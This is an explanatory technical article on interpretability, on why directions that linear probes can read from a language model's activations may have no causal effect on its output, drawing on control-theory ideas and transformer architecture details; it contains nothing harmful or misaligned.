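# Which represented directions can influence a model's behavior

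## What does it mean for a model to represent something as a direction?

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. An activation is the list it holds at one stage of its computation, and an activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which the point can move. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, have found directions that track properties such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, what year a person was born in, and whether a statement is true. As the property changes, the activation shifts along the direction, so anyone with access to the activations can read the property from them. Being able to read a property this way does not show that the network acts on it, because the rest of the network may respond to other directions entirely.

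In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which an earlier team had trained to predict a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network must track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called the belief state, and for this process one can compute exactly both the correct belief state and the prediction that should follow from it. An ordinary regression recovered the belief state from the network's activations almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. But when Emneby and colleagues moved the activations along the directions this regression relied on, in order to write in different beliefs, the predictions hardly changed. A second regression, with a penalty on large weights, had about forty times the error, yet edits along its directions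 changed the predictions largely as the new beliefs required.

The arithmetic of regression explains this. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions, and the weight that the regression puts on each is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the property and the position along the direction, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, λ is zero, and a direction along which the activations barely vary gets a huge weight as soon as it has a faint correlation with the property. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 90% of the regression's squared weight. Changing the activation's position along it did next to nothing to the output, which is what Emneby and colleagues mean by calling a direction causally inert.

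The same pattern appeared for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model. Copying one person's position along the unpenalized direction into the run for another person left the predicted decade as far from the target as making no edit, while using the penalized direction roughly halved the squared error. Testing on fresh data would have exposed the bad regression in Llama but not in the small transformer, where the unpenalized regression predicted unseen beliefs more accurately than the penalized one even though editing along its direction had no effect.

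### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", where the vector at "in" receives information from the vectors at "New", "Orleans" and "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry, which typically pushes negative entries to zero or close to it. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original length.

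Both blocks add their results to the vector they work on rather than overwriting it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

Any layer divides this process into two parts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls them the upstream system, which turns an input into an activation, and the downstream system, which turns the activation into an output. The upstream system determines which positions in activation space an activation can occupy, and the downstream system determines how its position affects the output.

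Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions, or to small sets of directions, in these activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with activations of only two numbers, plotted for many true and many false statements. If the true statements lie toward the head of some arrow and the false ones toward its tail, the arrow is a candidate direction of truth. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) collects a range of successes for the hypothesis in reading and editing activations, and points out that they do not explain why a deep nonlinear network should be so easy to read linearly. There is also contrary evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction of truth differed between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

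The hypothesis contains two claims. The first is that a linear measurement of the activation recovers the concept. The second is that moving the activation along the same direction changes the concept's value in the network's later computation. In the belief-state experiment, the first claim holds but the second fails.

### Reading and editing activations

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher fits to activations with known labels. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, unless the probe has only memorized a label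 for each word. To control for memorization, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature, and its strength measures how much of it the activation contains. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, using 400 short medical cases, and found 3,695 features whose strength was associated with the presence of a medical hazard. Setting the top 20 to the level typical of correctly detected hazards changed none of the model's triage decisions,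 and neither did the same edit to random features. This may be partly because the SAE was trained on very little text and used about 1,455 features per token, far more than the few it should use. But even a well-trained SAE only supplies candidates, because a feature can be active alongside a property without contributing to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore ranks SAE features both by their fit to a probe and by the output's sensitivity to them.

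Steering adds a multiple of some vector to an activation while the model runs. The vector is often the difference between two average activations. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) took the average activation of Gemma 3 4B on prompts about settled gains and losses and subtracted the average on prompts about open ones. The resulting direction separated new prompts of the two kinds, but adding it with either sign did not change the model's median wager. Other vectors have shifted honesty, harmlessness and refusal, although steering is not uniformly reliable, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). If a direction governs a behavior, adding it should bring the behavior on, and removing it from the activations should suppress the behavior (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026).

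Successful steering shows that pushing a model's activations along a direction by a given amount can change its output. Interpreting the result requires knowing the size of the push and the effect of random pushes. When Basu and colleagues steered Qwen toward detecting hazards, the hazard vector corrected 5 of 79 missed hazards at a low strength, while a random vector corrected 7. At ten times that strength, the hazard vector corrected 19.

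Activation patching avoids made-up vectors by copying activations from one real run into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on an image model that counts objects. They gave it a picture with two objects and a copy with one object erased, and it answered two and one. They then reran the second picture, but replaced the activation at the erased spot with the one from the first run, and let the computation continue. If the answer moves from one toward two, the copied activation influences the count. A narrower version, subspace patching, copies only the position along a chosen direction. For a direction v of length one, a base run and a source run, the edit is

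$$\Delta a = (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. This is the edit that Emneby and colleagues made for birth years.

### Directions that a matrix cannot respond to

A direction can carry a property perfectly and still have no effect if the next step in the network discards it. An activation of two numbers can be treated as a place on a map, with an east–west and a north–south coordinate. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix that keeps only the east–west coordinate. Two places due north and south of each other then give the same result. The north–south line is the matrix's null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero. The east–west line is its row space, and only the part of an activation along that line affects the result.

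Suppose a matrix keeps only the east-west component of an activation. If true statements lie in the north and false ones in the south, a probe on the activations will separate them without error, but the matrix will drop the difference. Moving an activation one unit north-east moves it about 0.7 units east, and the matrix passes on that part. In a transformer, many blocks read the same residual stream, so what one matrix drops may still pass through another. A direction has no effect on the output only if every path to the output drops it.

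Deleting a direction may not show whether a model needs a property, because the activation may also store that property elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a network that stores a property y twice, so that the activation is (y, y). If a probe reads y from the first coordinate and a researcher deletes that coordinate, the activation becomes (0, y), and a new probe can still read y just as accurately. The model fails if the downstream system uses the first coordinate and is unaffected if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needed y, because y is still in the activation. When Jiang deleted a single probe direction in small trained networks, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

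### Carrying information and using it

Part of the trouble is the word "represent". In machine learning, as Harding observes, people often call any intermediate activation a representation, whatever it does. A more demanding sense is that the activation carries information about X, as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(X; h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h)$$

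where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X | h) is what remains of it once the activation h is known. A successful probe guarantees that this quantity is above some threshold.

Information of this kind is everywhere, though. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink that was available where it was printed. Error is also hard to account for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that definition, a state that represented only what it carried information about could never be mistaken.

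Most philosophers who address the question therefore also require that the system use the information. Shea describes representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task. Yetman requires that the state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to exploit this information, that doing so enable robust behavior related to the feature, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk fails the second condition, because they cannot exploit the map's information about the streets.

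Harding's criteria are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, each with its own test. A successful probe shows that an activation carries information about a property. To test for use, one reduces that information, leaves the activation's other information intact, and checks whether the model does its task worse. Nobody knows how the downstream system decodes the property, so Harding uses probes as a substitute and counts an edit only if it makes every successful and plausible probe less certain. Leaving other information intact is also hard. If a model completing "The man with the children ___ at us" uses information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make "waves" and "wave" about equally likely. An edit that also reduced information about which noun is the subject could have the same effect, because the verb could then agree with either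 "man" or "children".

Misrepresentation matters because explanations of mistakes depend on it. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech and the downstream system then treats the word as a verb.

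Herrmann and Levinstein require more because they want to know when a state resembles a belief. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence (the model should not represent both a statement and its negation as true), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Accuracy alone is weak evidence. In their earlier work, probes that had distinguished true from false statements with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added to the test. They regard a separate misrepresentation criterion as redundant because testing for use already involves making the state false. For example, if researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, a model that uses the direction should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

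Yetman also does not include misrepresentation as a criterion, so there is real disagreement about whether it belongs in the definition. The idea still seems worth keeping for experiments. Almost any large enough edit makes a model perform worse, so a drop in performance is weak evidence of what a direction represents. It is much stronger evidence if the output changes to what it would be if the altered content were true. Emneby and colleagues score their edits by comparing the output with what the new belief implies.

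### Four properties of a direction

Several cases lie between information that is merely present in a model and information that the model uses, and distinguishing them requires four terms.

A direction is *decodable* for a property if a probe can read the property from it. It is *reachable* if some change in the model's input moves the activation along it. A decodable direction is always reachable to some extent, because a probe can't read a property from a position that never changes. But the extent can be tiny, as it was for the direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸. Many reachable directions match no property that anyone has thought to look for.

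Whether a direction is *able to affect the output* depends only on the downstream system, for a given size of push, set of inputs, and choice of outputs. A claim that a direction is causally inert should state all three. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering and monitoring systems, the exact counterpart of "reachable" is "controllable", and the exact counterpart of "able to affect the output" is "observable". "Observable" in this sense is unrelated to what a researcher can see.

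Finally, the model may *use the direction on ordinary inputs*, meaning that these inputs move the activation along the direction by enough to change the output. A direction is dormant if ordinary inputs hardly move the activation along it, but steering along it would change the output. To show that the model uses a direction, an experimenter has to make changes of the size and kind that ordinary inputs produce.

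## What do controllability and observability say about a direction inside a network?

Control engineers describe a machine by its inputs, its outputs and its state, the list of internal numbers that links the two. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, writes a linear system as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx$$

where u is the input, x the state and y the output. The matrix G determines how the input pushes the state, F how the state changes by itself, and H how the output depends on the state. The system is completely controllable if no choice of coordinates splits off a group of state variables that neither the input nor the other variables affect. It is completely observable if no choice of coordinates splits off a group that affects neither the output nor the other variables.

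One of Kalman's examples shows why the words "no choice of coordinates" matter. In a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor of matched size, the input is a voltage and the output is a current. The voltage drives both the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor, and both contribute to the current, so checking them one at a time would not reveal anything uncontrollable or unobservable. But the voltage pushes flux and charge equally, so their sum is controllable and their difference is not. Apart from a part that follows the voltage directly, the current depends only on the difference, so the sum is not observable but the difference is. Neurons can behave the same way, so controllability and observability have to be checked for directions as well as single neurons.

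### Layers as time steps

A network fits this description if each layer counts as one time step. Take a network with no nonlinear functions, in which each layer just multiplies the previous activation by a matrix. For any hidden layer h, the matrices before it multiply together into one matrix B, and the matrices after it into one matrix C:

$$h = Bx, \qquad y = Ch$$

Here x is the network's input. The reachable subspace is the range of B, which contains every activation that some input can produce. The unobservable subspace is the null space of C, which contains every change to h that leaves the output unchanged. In a nonlinear network, B and C are Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) evaluated at one input, and they describe only small changes around that input.

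Kalman's controllability describes where later inputs can take the state, but a hidden layer receives no later inputs. The relevant concept for a network is reachability, which describes where earlier inputs could have put the activation. The two concepts are equivalent for linear systems with constant matrices, such as those Kalman uses for most calculations.

Kalman then proves that the state of any linear system splits into four parts, a result now known as the Kalman decomposition. One part is both controllable and observable, one is only controllable, one is only observable, and one is neither. Many coordinate systems achieve the split, but the number of variables in each part is always the same. Only the part that is both controllable and observable links the output to the input, so someone who can only vary the inputs and record the outputs can identify only that part. Gilbert (1963),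 in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gives the same partition and credits Kalman with the concepts. Gilbert also warns that if the variables in the other three parts grow large, nonlinear couplings that the linear model neglects may start to matter.

A hidden layer with four coordinates can contain one direction of each kind. For example, the inputs could be two numbers, t and c, with activation h = (t, c, 0, 0) and outputs h₁ and h₃.

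| Coordinate | Value | Do inputs move it? | Does an output depend on it? | Effect of adding 1 to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | yes | yes | first output rises by 1 |
| 2 | c | yes | no | none |
| 3 | 0 | no | yes | second output rises by 1 |
| 4 | 0 | no | no | none |

The outputs are (t, 0) whatever the value of c. Coordinate 2 therefore carries c but affects nothing, and coordinate 3 is dormant. Varying the inputs and recording the outputs reveals only coordinate 1. A probe can also find coordinate 2 and read c from it without error. Steering reveals coordinate 3 by making the second output nonzero, which no input can do.

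### When two properties are correlated

So far t and c have been free to vary separately. Suppose instead that t is how likely a statement is to be true, c is how often people repeat it, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the researcher's data, each with mean zero and variance one. An unpenalized regression for c still puts all its weight on coordinate 2, because that coordinate contains c exactly.

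Now suppose the network stores c at a tenth of its size, so that h = (t, 0.1c, 0, 0), and the regression has a mild penalty (λ/n = 0.1). The probe's weights become 0.80 on coordinate 1 and 0.26 on coordinate 2. Its readings have a correlation of 0.91 with c, almost entirely because they follow t. Changing c in the input while holding t fixed changes no output. But adding the probe's weight vector to the activation moves coordinate 1, which changes the first output, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network acts on how often people repeat a statement.

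The penalty causes this error by favoring directions along which the activations vary a lot, which is also how it helped the regression of Emneby and colleagues. A high-variance direction may well affect the output, but the effect can involve a different property from the one labeled in the probe's data.

When t and c vary independently across inputs, the probe's correlation with c falls from 0.91 to 0.03, which reveals the mistake. If t and c always vary together in the available inputs, the activations lie along a single line, and no analysis of them can determine which property the line represents. What counts as reachable depends on the inputs under study.

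### A probe vector is not the feature's direction

Correlated labels are not the only way to pick a misleading direction. Let s be a property of interest, n an unrelated disturbance, and let the activation be

$$h = (s + n,\; n)$$

The probe (1, −1) reads s exactly because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the disturbance. But when s rises by 1, the activation moves along (1, 0), not (1, −1), because s appears only in the first coordinate.

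Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, which equals s + 2n. Raising s by 1 raises the output by 1. Adding the probe vector (1, −1) raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the probe's reading rises by 2 but the output doesn't change. A researcher who saw the reading rise with no change in behavior would wrongly conclude that s does not affect the output.

Changing only the output can produce the opposite error. If the output is h₂, which equals n, s has no effect on it, but adding the probe vector lowers it by 1.

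In general, the effect of a property on the output is the product C·a, where a is the direction along which the property moves the activation. The probe vector does not appear in this product. It is used to measure the property, and a good probe vector depends as much on the disturbances it must cancel as on the property itself.

Researchers still steer along probe vectors because, for a linear probe, the smallest edit that changes the reading by a given amount is always a multiple of the weight vector. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) steer robot policies with the smallest edit that brings a probe's reading into a target range. In the example above, the smallest edit that raises the reading of s by 1 is (½, −½), which leaves h₁ + h₂ unchanged. Raising s itself by 1 produces the edit (1, 0), which is about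 40% longer and raises the output by 1. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that their edits do change what the robots do, so their probe vectors must overlap with something the policies respond to, although the way the vectors are constructed doesn't guarantee this.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, in classifiers that decode mental states from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, open with the same example, in which one channel records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat and another records the distractor alone. The best classifier weights both channels equally strongly, although only one contains the signal. In a second example, two conditions differ only in channel 1, yet the best linear classifier weights channel 2 twice as strongly as channel 1. The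 channels share noise, and using channel 2 to cancel it raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Their formula turns one into the other. For a single property with filter w, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

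The numerator is the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's reading. For h = (s + n, n) with s and n uncorrelated, the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), which is correct because only the first coordinate contains s. The weights can be interpreted as a pattern only when the channels are uncorrelated, and Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of real brain data. There is little reason to expect the coordinates of a language model's activations to be uncorrelated either.

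For a property with two values, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Steering vectors computed by subtracting one average from the other are therefore patterns, not filters, which is an argument for preferring them to probe weights for changing behavior.

Patterns also have weaknesses. If s and n have variance one and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance of the activation with s is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Adding this vector raises h₁ + h₂ by 2, which is how much the output tends to rise with s across the data, but twice the rise that s alone causes. A pattern also describes only the part of the network before the activation. In the four-coordinate example, if c and t are uncorrelated, the pattern for c is coordinate 2, which doesn't affect any output.

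### From yes or no to how much

In a trained network, hardly any direction is exactly unreachable or has exactly zero influence. Moore (1981) points out in *Principal component analysis in linear systems* that arbitrarily small changes to a model can change the dimensions of Kalman's subspaces. If the readout weight on coordinate 2 were 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, the coordinate would count as observable, but the change would make no practical difference. It is more useful to measure how far inputs move the activation along a direction and how strongly the output responds to that movement.

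Two matrices answer this, and for linear systems control engineers call them the controllability and observability Gramians. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, replace them with averages over data, which also work for nonlinear systems:

$$W_x = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$$

Here h is the activation, measured from a reference point such as its mean, and J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to h. For a unit vector v, vᵀW_x v is the variance of the activations along v, and vᵀW_g v is the average squared rate of change of the output as h moves along v.

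Principal component analysis, the most common way to shorten a long list of variables, keeps the directions with the highest variance and drops the rest. Otto and colleagues looked for an alternative because it fails for some fluid flows, in which disturbances with little energy, and so little variance, strongly influence how the flow develops. A direction with low variance can therefore still have a strong influence.

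Multiplying the variance and the sensitivity of each coordinate does not solve the problem. Take h = (u, u) and the output h₁ − h₂, a stripped-down version of Kalman's circuit. With u of variance one, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, but the output is always zero. The product of the two matrices gets this right:

$$W_x W_g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

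Moore's balanced truncation builds on this product. It changes coordinates so that both matrices become diagonal and equal, which makes each new coordinate as easy to move as it is influential. The shared diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of W_xW_g. Truncation keeps only the coordinates with the largest values. Measuring one neuron in units ten times smaller multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its sensitivity by 100, but doesn't change the Hankel singular values.

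For h = (s + n, n) with output h₁ + h₂, and s and n uncorrelated with variance one, the product has one nonzero eigenvalue, 5, which is the variance of the output. Its eigenvector, (3, 2), is the pattern, and the method also gives a filter, (1, 1), which measures the activation's position along that direction. Balanced truncation keeps a pattern and a filter for every direction it retains, and the two generally differ. In this example, the pattern is not that of s or n, and the filter is not the one for either variable. The calculation finds the direction that drives the output, but a researcher still has to find out which concepts, if any, move the activation along it.

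Otto and colleagues prove a bound on the error from truncation. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and one predicts the output from the retained coordinates by averaging over the rest, the mean squared error is at most the sum of the squares of the dropped Hankel singular values. Activations in real networks need not be Gaussian, but Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for much wider classes of distributions. They also explain why it helps to compute gradients as well as try out pushes. If a linear map responds to only r of n directions, r random gradients will almost always reveal all of them, while pushes in general have to cover all n directions.

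The product misses directions that steering could use but ordinary inputs don't activate. In the four-coordinate example with uncorrelated inputs, W_x has the diagonal (1, 1, 0, 0) and W_g has (1, 0, 1, 0), so the product has (1, 0, 0, 0). The dormant coordinate 3 therefore gets the same score as the useless coordinate 4. That score is correct for what the network does on ordinary inputs, but W_g by itself is the better measure of what an intervention could do.

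Averaging over inputs can also hide a direction's influence. If a direction changes the output one for one on a single input in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, its average squared influence is 0.0001. If the behavior of interest is rare, the average should include inputs on which it occurs.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same idea from one layer to the next. Its method drops directions with almost no variance, rescales the rest to equal variance, and then drops those that do not affect the next layer. After the rescaling, ranking directions by sensitivity alone amounts to ranking them by the product. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves that if the layers are linear, each feature in this basis affects only one feature in the next layer. The method found features more relevant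 to the computation than principal components were in a small modular addition network and an image classifier, but it brought no substantial gain in interpretability on two small language models. One possible reason is that the method assumes there are no more features than dimensions, which may be false of language models.

### Moon's calculation for small networks

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computes Gramians for networks small enough to check by hand. The smallest has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Moon stacks the four hidden neurons into one state and, at the input 0.5, finds

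$$B = (0.740,\; -0.238,\; 0.464,\; 0.073), \qquad C = (0,\; 0,\; 0.689,\; -0.438)$$

Each entry of B is the derivative of one neuron with respect to the input, and each entry of C is the derivative of the output with respect to one neuron. Squaring a neuron's entry in B gives its controllability, and squaring its entry in C gives its observability. Both neurons in the first hidden layer have zero observability because C contains only direct connections to the output. Moon says that only the second hidden layer is "directly observable".

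These zeros understate the observability of the first-layer neurons, which affect the output through the second layer. The full downstream Jacobian, calculated from Moon's published weights and derivatives, is about 0.270 for one first-layer neuron and −0.370 for the other, so their observabilities are 0.073 and 0.137. The larger figure is not far below the 0.192 of the second neuron in the second layer. Moon gets zeros by setting the matrix that carries the state from one time step to the next to zero, reasoning that the network has no recurrence. But if layers are time steps, that matrix is the map from the first hidden layer to the second.

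The two layers need separate calculations because any effect that passes through the first layer also passes through the second. For the first layer, multiplying each neuron's response to the input by its influence on the output and adding the products gives 0.740 × 0.270 + 0.238 × 0.370 ≈ 0.288. For the second layer, the same calculation gives 0.464 × 0.689 − 0.073 × 0.438 ≈ 0.288. Both sums equal the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, and also the single nonzero Hankel singular value that Moon reports. Filling in the zeros in the stacked C would count this effect twice and give 0.576.

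Moon also scores each neuron's importance by its squared share in the leading eigenvector of the product of the Gramians. In a network with one input, that eigenvector is always B rescaled to length one, regardless of how much each neuron influences the output, provided the input has some effect. The scores therefore rank neurons by how strongly the input moves them, so a neuron that responds strongly but affects nothing would rank high. In the first layer, the second neuron's score is about a tenth of the first neuron's (0.020 against 0.191), yet it accounts for 0.088 of the total derivative of 0.288, or about 31%. The Gramians are sound tools for finding influential directions, but this eigenvector alone does not measure a neuron's influence.

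In a slightly larger network, with two inputs and two outputs, the results depend heavily on the input. Moon reports that the leading Hankel singular value falls from 0.198 at one input to 0.060 at another, where many neurons have strongly negative inputs and barely respond to changes. The published weights give a second value nearer 0.03, a steeper fall. A Gramian computed at a single input is therefore a poor guide to a network's behavior at other inputs.

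### Two meanings of "observable"

In interpretability research, "observable" sometimes means that a monitor can read something from the activations. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measures how well a linear probe predicts a language model's loss on each token, beyond what can be predicted from the model's confidence in its output and the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2, the correlation between probe and loss falls from 0.514 to 0.289 when these two factors are controlled for. Carmichael calls the corrected quantity observability and states that it concerns what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's own computation uses. The direction that such a probe reads could therefore be completely unobservable in Kalman's sense, like coordinate 2.

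Buurmeijer and colleagues define a feature, which is an attribute of the robot's behavior, as observable at a layer if some function of that layer's activations gives its value, and as controllable if some edit to the layer brings it into a chosen range. Their "controllable" is close to Kalman's "observable" because both require that a change to the layer reach the output.

| Question | Kalman's term | Term in Buurmeijer and colleagues |
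|---|---|---|
| Can inputs move the activation this way? | controllable | none |
| Can someone with access to the activations read the feature? | none | observable |
| Can a change to the activation alter the output? | observable | controllable (for a chosen target) |

The two uses differ in what they count as the output. Kalman's observer sees only what the system puts out, so a variable that doesn't affect the output is hidden. A researcher with a probe in effect has a sensor on every neuron. The output is then the activation itself, so C is the identity matrix, its null space contains only the zero vector, and every direction is observable.

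## Where in a transformer can a direction have no effect?

Training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a direction in a real transformer is exactly inert only where the architecture forces it to be. The biggest such place is inside the MLP block. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. The longer vector between the up-projection and the down-projection has 3,072, and these hidden numbers leave the block only through the down-projection. A matrix with 768 rows can respond to at most 768 independent directions, so its null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

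A random direction in this space therefore has, on average, at least three quarters of its squared length in the null space. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the null space, k the dimension of the null space and n the dimension of the whole space. For a random vector v of length one, no direction is favored and the squared entries sum to one, so the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by n. Hence

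$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Pv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[v^\top P v] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P)}{n} = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{2304}{3072} = \frac{3}{4}$$

With so many dimensions, individual draws stay within a few percentage points of this average. The remaining quarter of the squared length corresponds to half the length, so the part of a random push that affects the down-projection's output is about half as long as the whole push.

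Averaged over the 3,072 neurons, the share of a neuron's axis that lies in the null space is also tr(P)/n, or three quarters. But changing a single neuron still changes what the block writes to the stream, unless all of that neuron's output weights are zero. The directions with no effect are combinations of neurons, such as the difference between two neurons with identical output weights. Some patching experiments produce misleading effects by using this null space.

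The proportion has not changed much in recent dense models. Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 4 E4B has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and an MLP hidden layer of 10,240, according to *Enemray* (2026). Each down-projection therefore loses at least 7,680 dimensions, again three quarters of the hidden layer.

Many large models instead split the MLP into experts and use only a few for each token. In A.X K2, the residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, each expert's hidden layer has 2,048, and each token uses 8 of 256 experts (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Each expert's down-projection maps to a larger space, so the dimension counts give no reason to expect a null space. But the block adds up the experts' outputs, so changes to several experts can cancel in ways that studying one expert at a time would miss. Eight experts have 16,384 hidden dimensions in total, so at least 9,216 dimensions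 of joint changes cancel in the sum.

### What normalization and softmax remove

In GPT-2, every block rescales the residual stream before using it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write this step, called LayerNorm, as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where m(x) is the mean of the activation's entries, Var(x) is their variance, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned vectors that scale and shift each entry. Adding the same number to every entry raises the mean by that number and leaves the variance alone, so the result stays the same. The unembedding, the final matrix that produces the scores for possible next tokens, also receives the stream through a LayerNorm. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) is therefore inert at every layer of GPT-2's stream, for pushes of any size.

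Gemma 4 has no such direction because it uses RMSNorm (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean.

Both kinds of normalization also discard the activation's overall size. Doubling the activation after the last block changes the prediction negligibly, and only through ε. The direction with almost no effect is therefore the activation's own direction, which differs from one input to the next. Doubling the activation in a middle layer does matter, because later blocks then add outputs of the usual size to a vector twice as large. Gemma 4 also normalizes each block's output, so doubling everything an MLP block produces has almost no effect at any layer.

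The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, removes one more direction. If z is the list of scores, then for any number c

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so raising every score equally leaves every probability as it was. This is a direction in the space of scores, and there may be no direction in the residual stream that produces exactly this shift. GPT-2's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, so it has no forced null space either, though Stolfo and colleagues found directions that it almost ignores and that the model uses through the final LayerNorm.

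Attention also uses a softmax. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, so the query matters only through the differences between keys. A 17-token prompt has at most 16 independent differences, so in GPT-2 small, where queries have 64 dimensions, at least 48 dimensions of the last token's query are inert in each head. At the first token there is only one key, so the attention weight is always 1 and the entire query is inert. The number of inert dimensions shrinks as the text grows.

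### Activations that no later step uses

A direction can also be inert because of its token position. Suppose a model processes a prompt and we only use its prediction for the next token. In the last layer, the earlier tokens contribute to that prediction through their keys and values. The layer's later computations at those positions only affect predictions that nobody uses, so the activations there after the last layer are inert in all 768 dimensions. They do matter during training, because the training objective includes the prediction at every position.

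This region is much larger in Gemma 4 E4B. To save memory, the last 18 of its 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers instead of computing their own, so their activations at one token cannot affect other tokens through attention. At layer 30, a probe on a word in the middle of a prompt may accurately read a property from an activation that cannot influence the answer, although the activation at the prompt's last token feeds directly into it.

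Local attention in the last layer would have a similar effect, because activations entering that layer from positions outside its window could not affect the next token. Most Gemma 4 layers are local, with a window of 512 or 1,024 tokens depending on the model's size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card states that the final layer is always global, so this does not happen in Gemma 4.

| Activation | Inert in GPT-2 small | Inert in Gemma 4 E4B |
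|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer | at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions | at least 7,680 of 10,240 |
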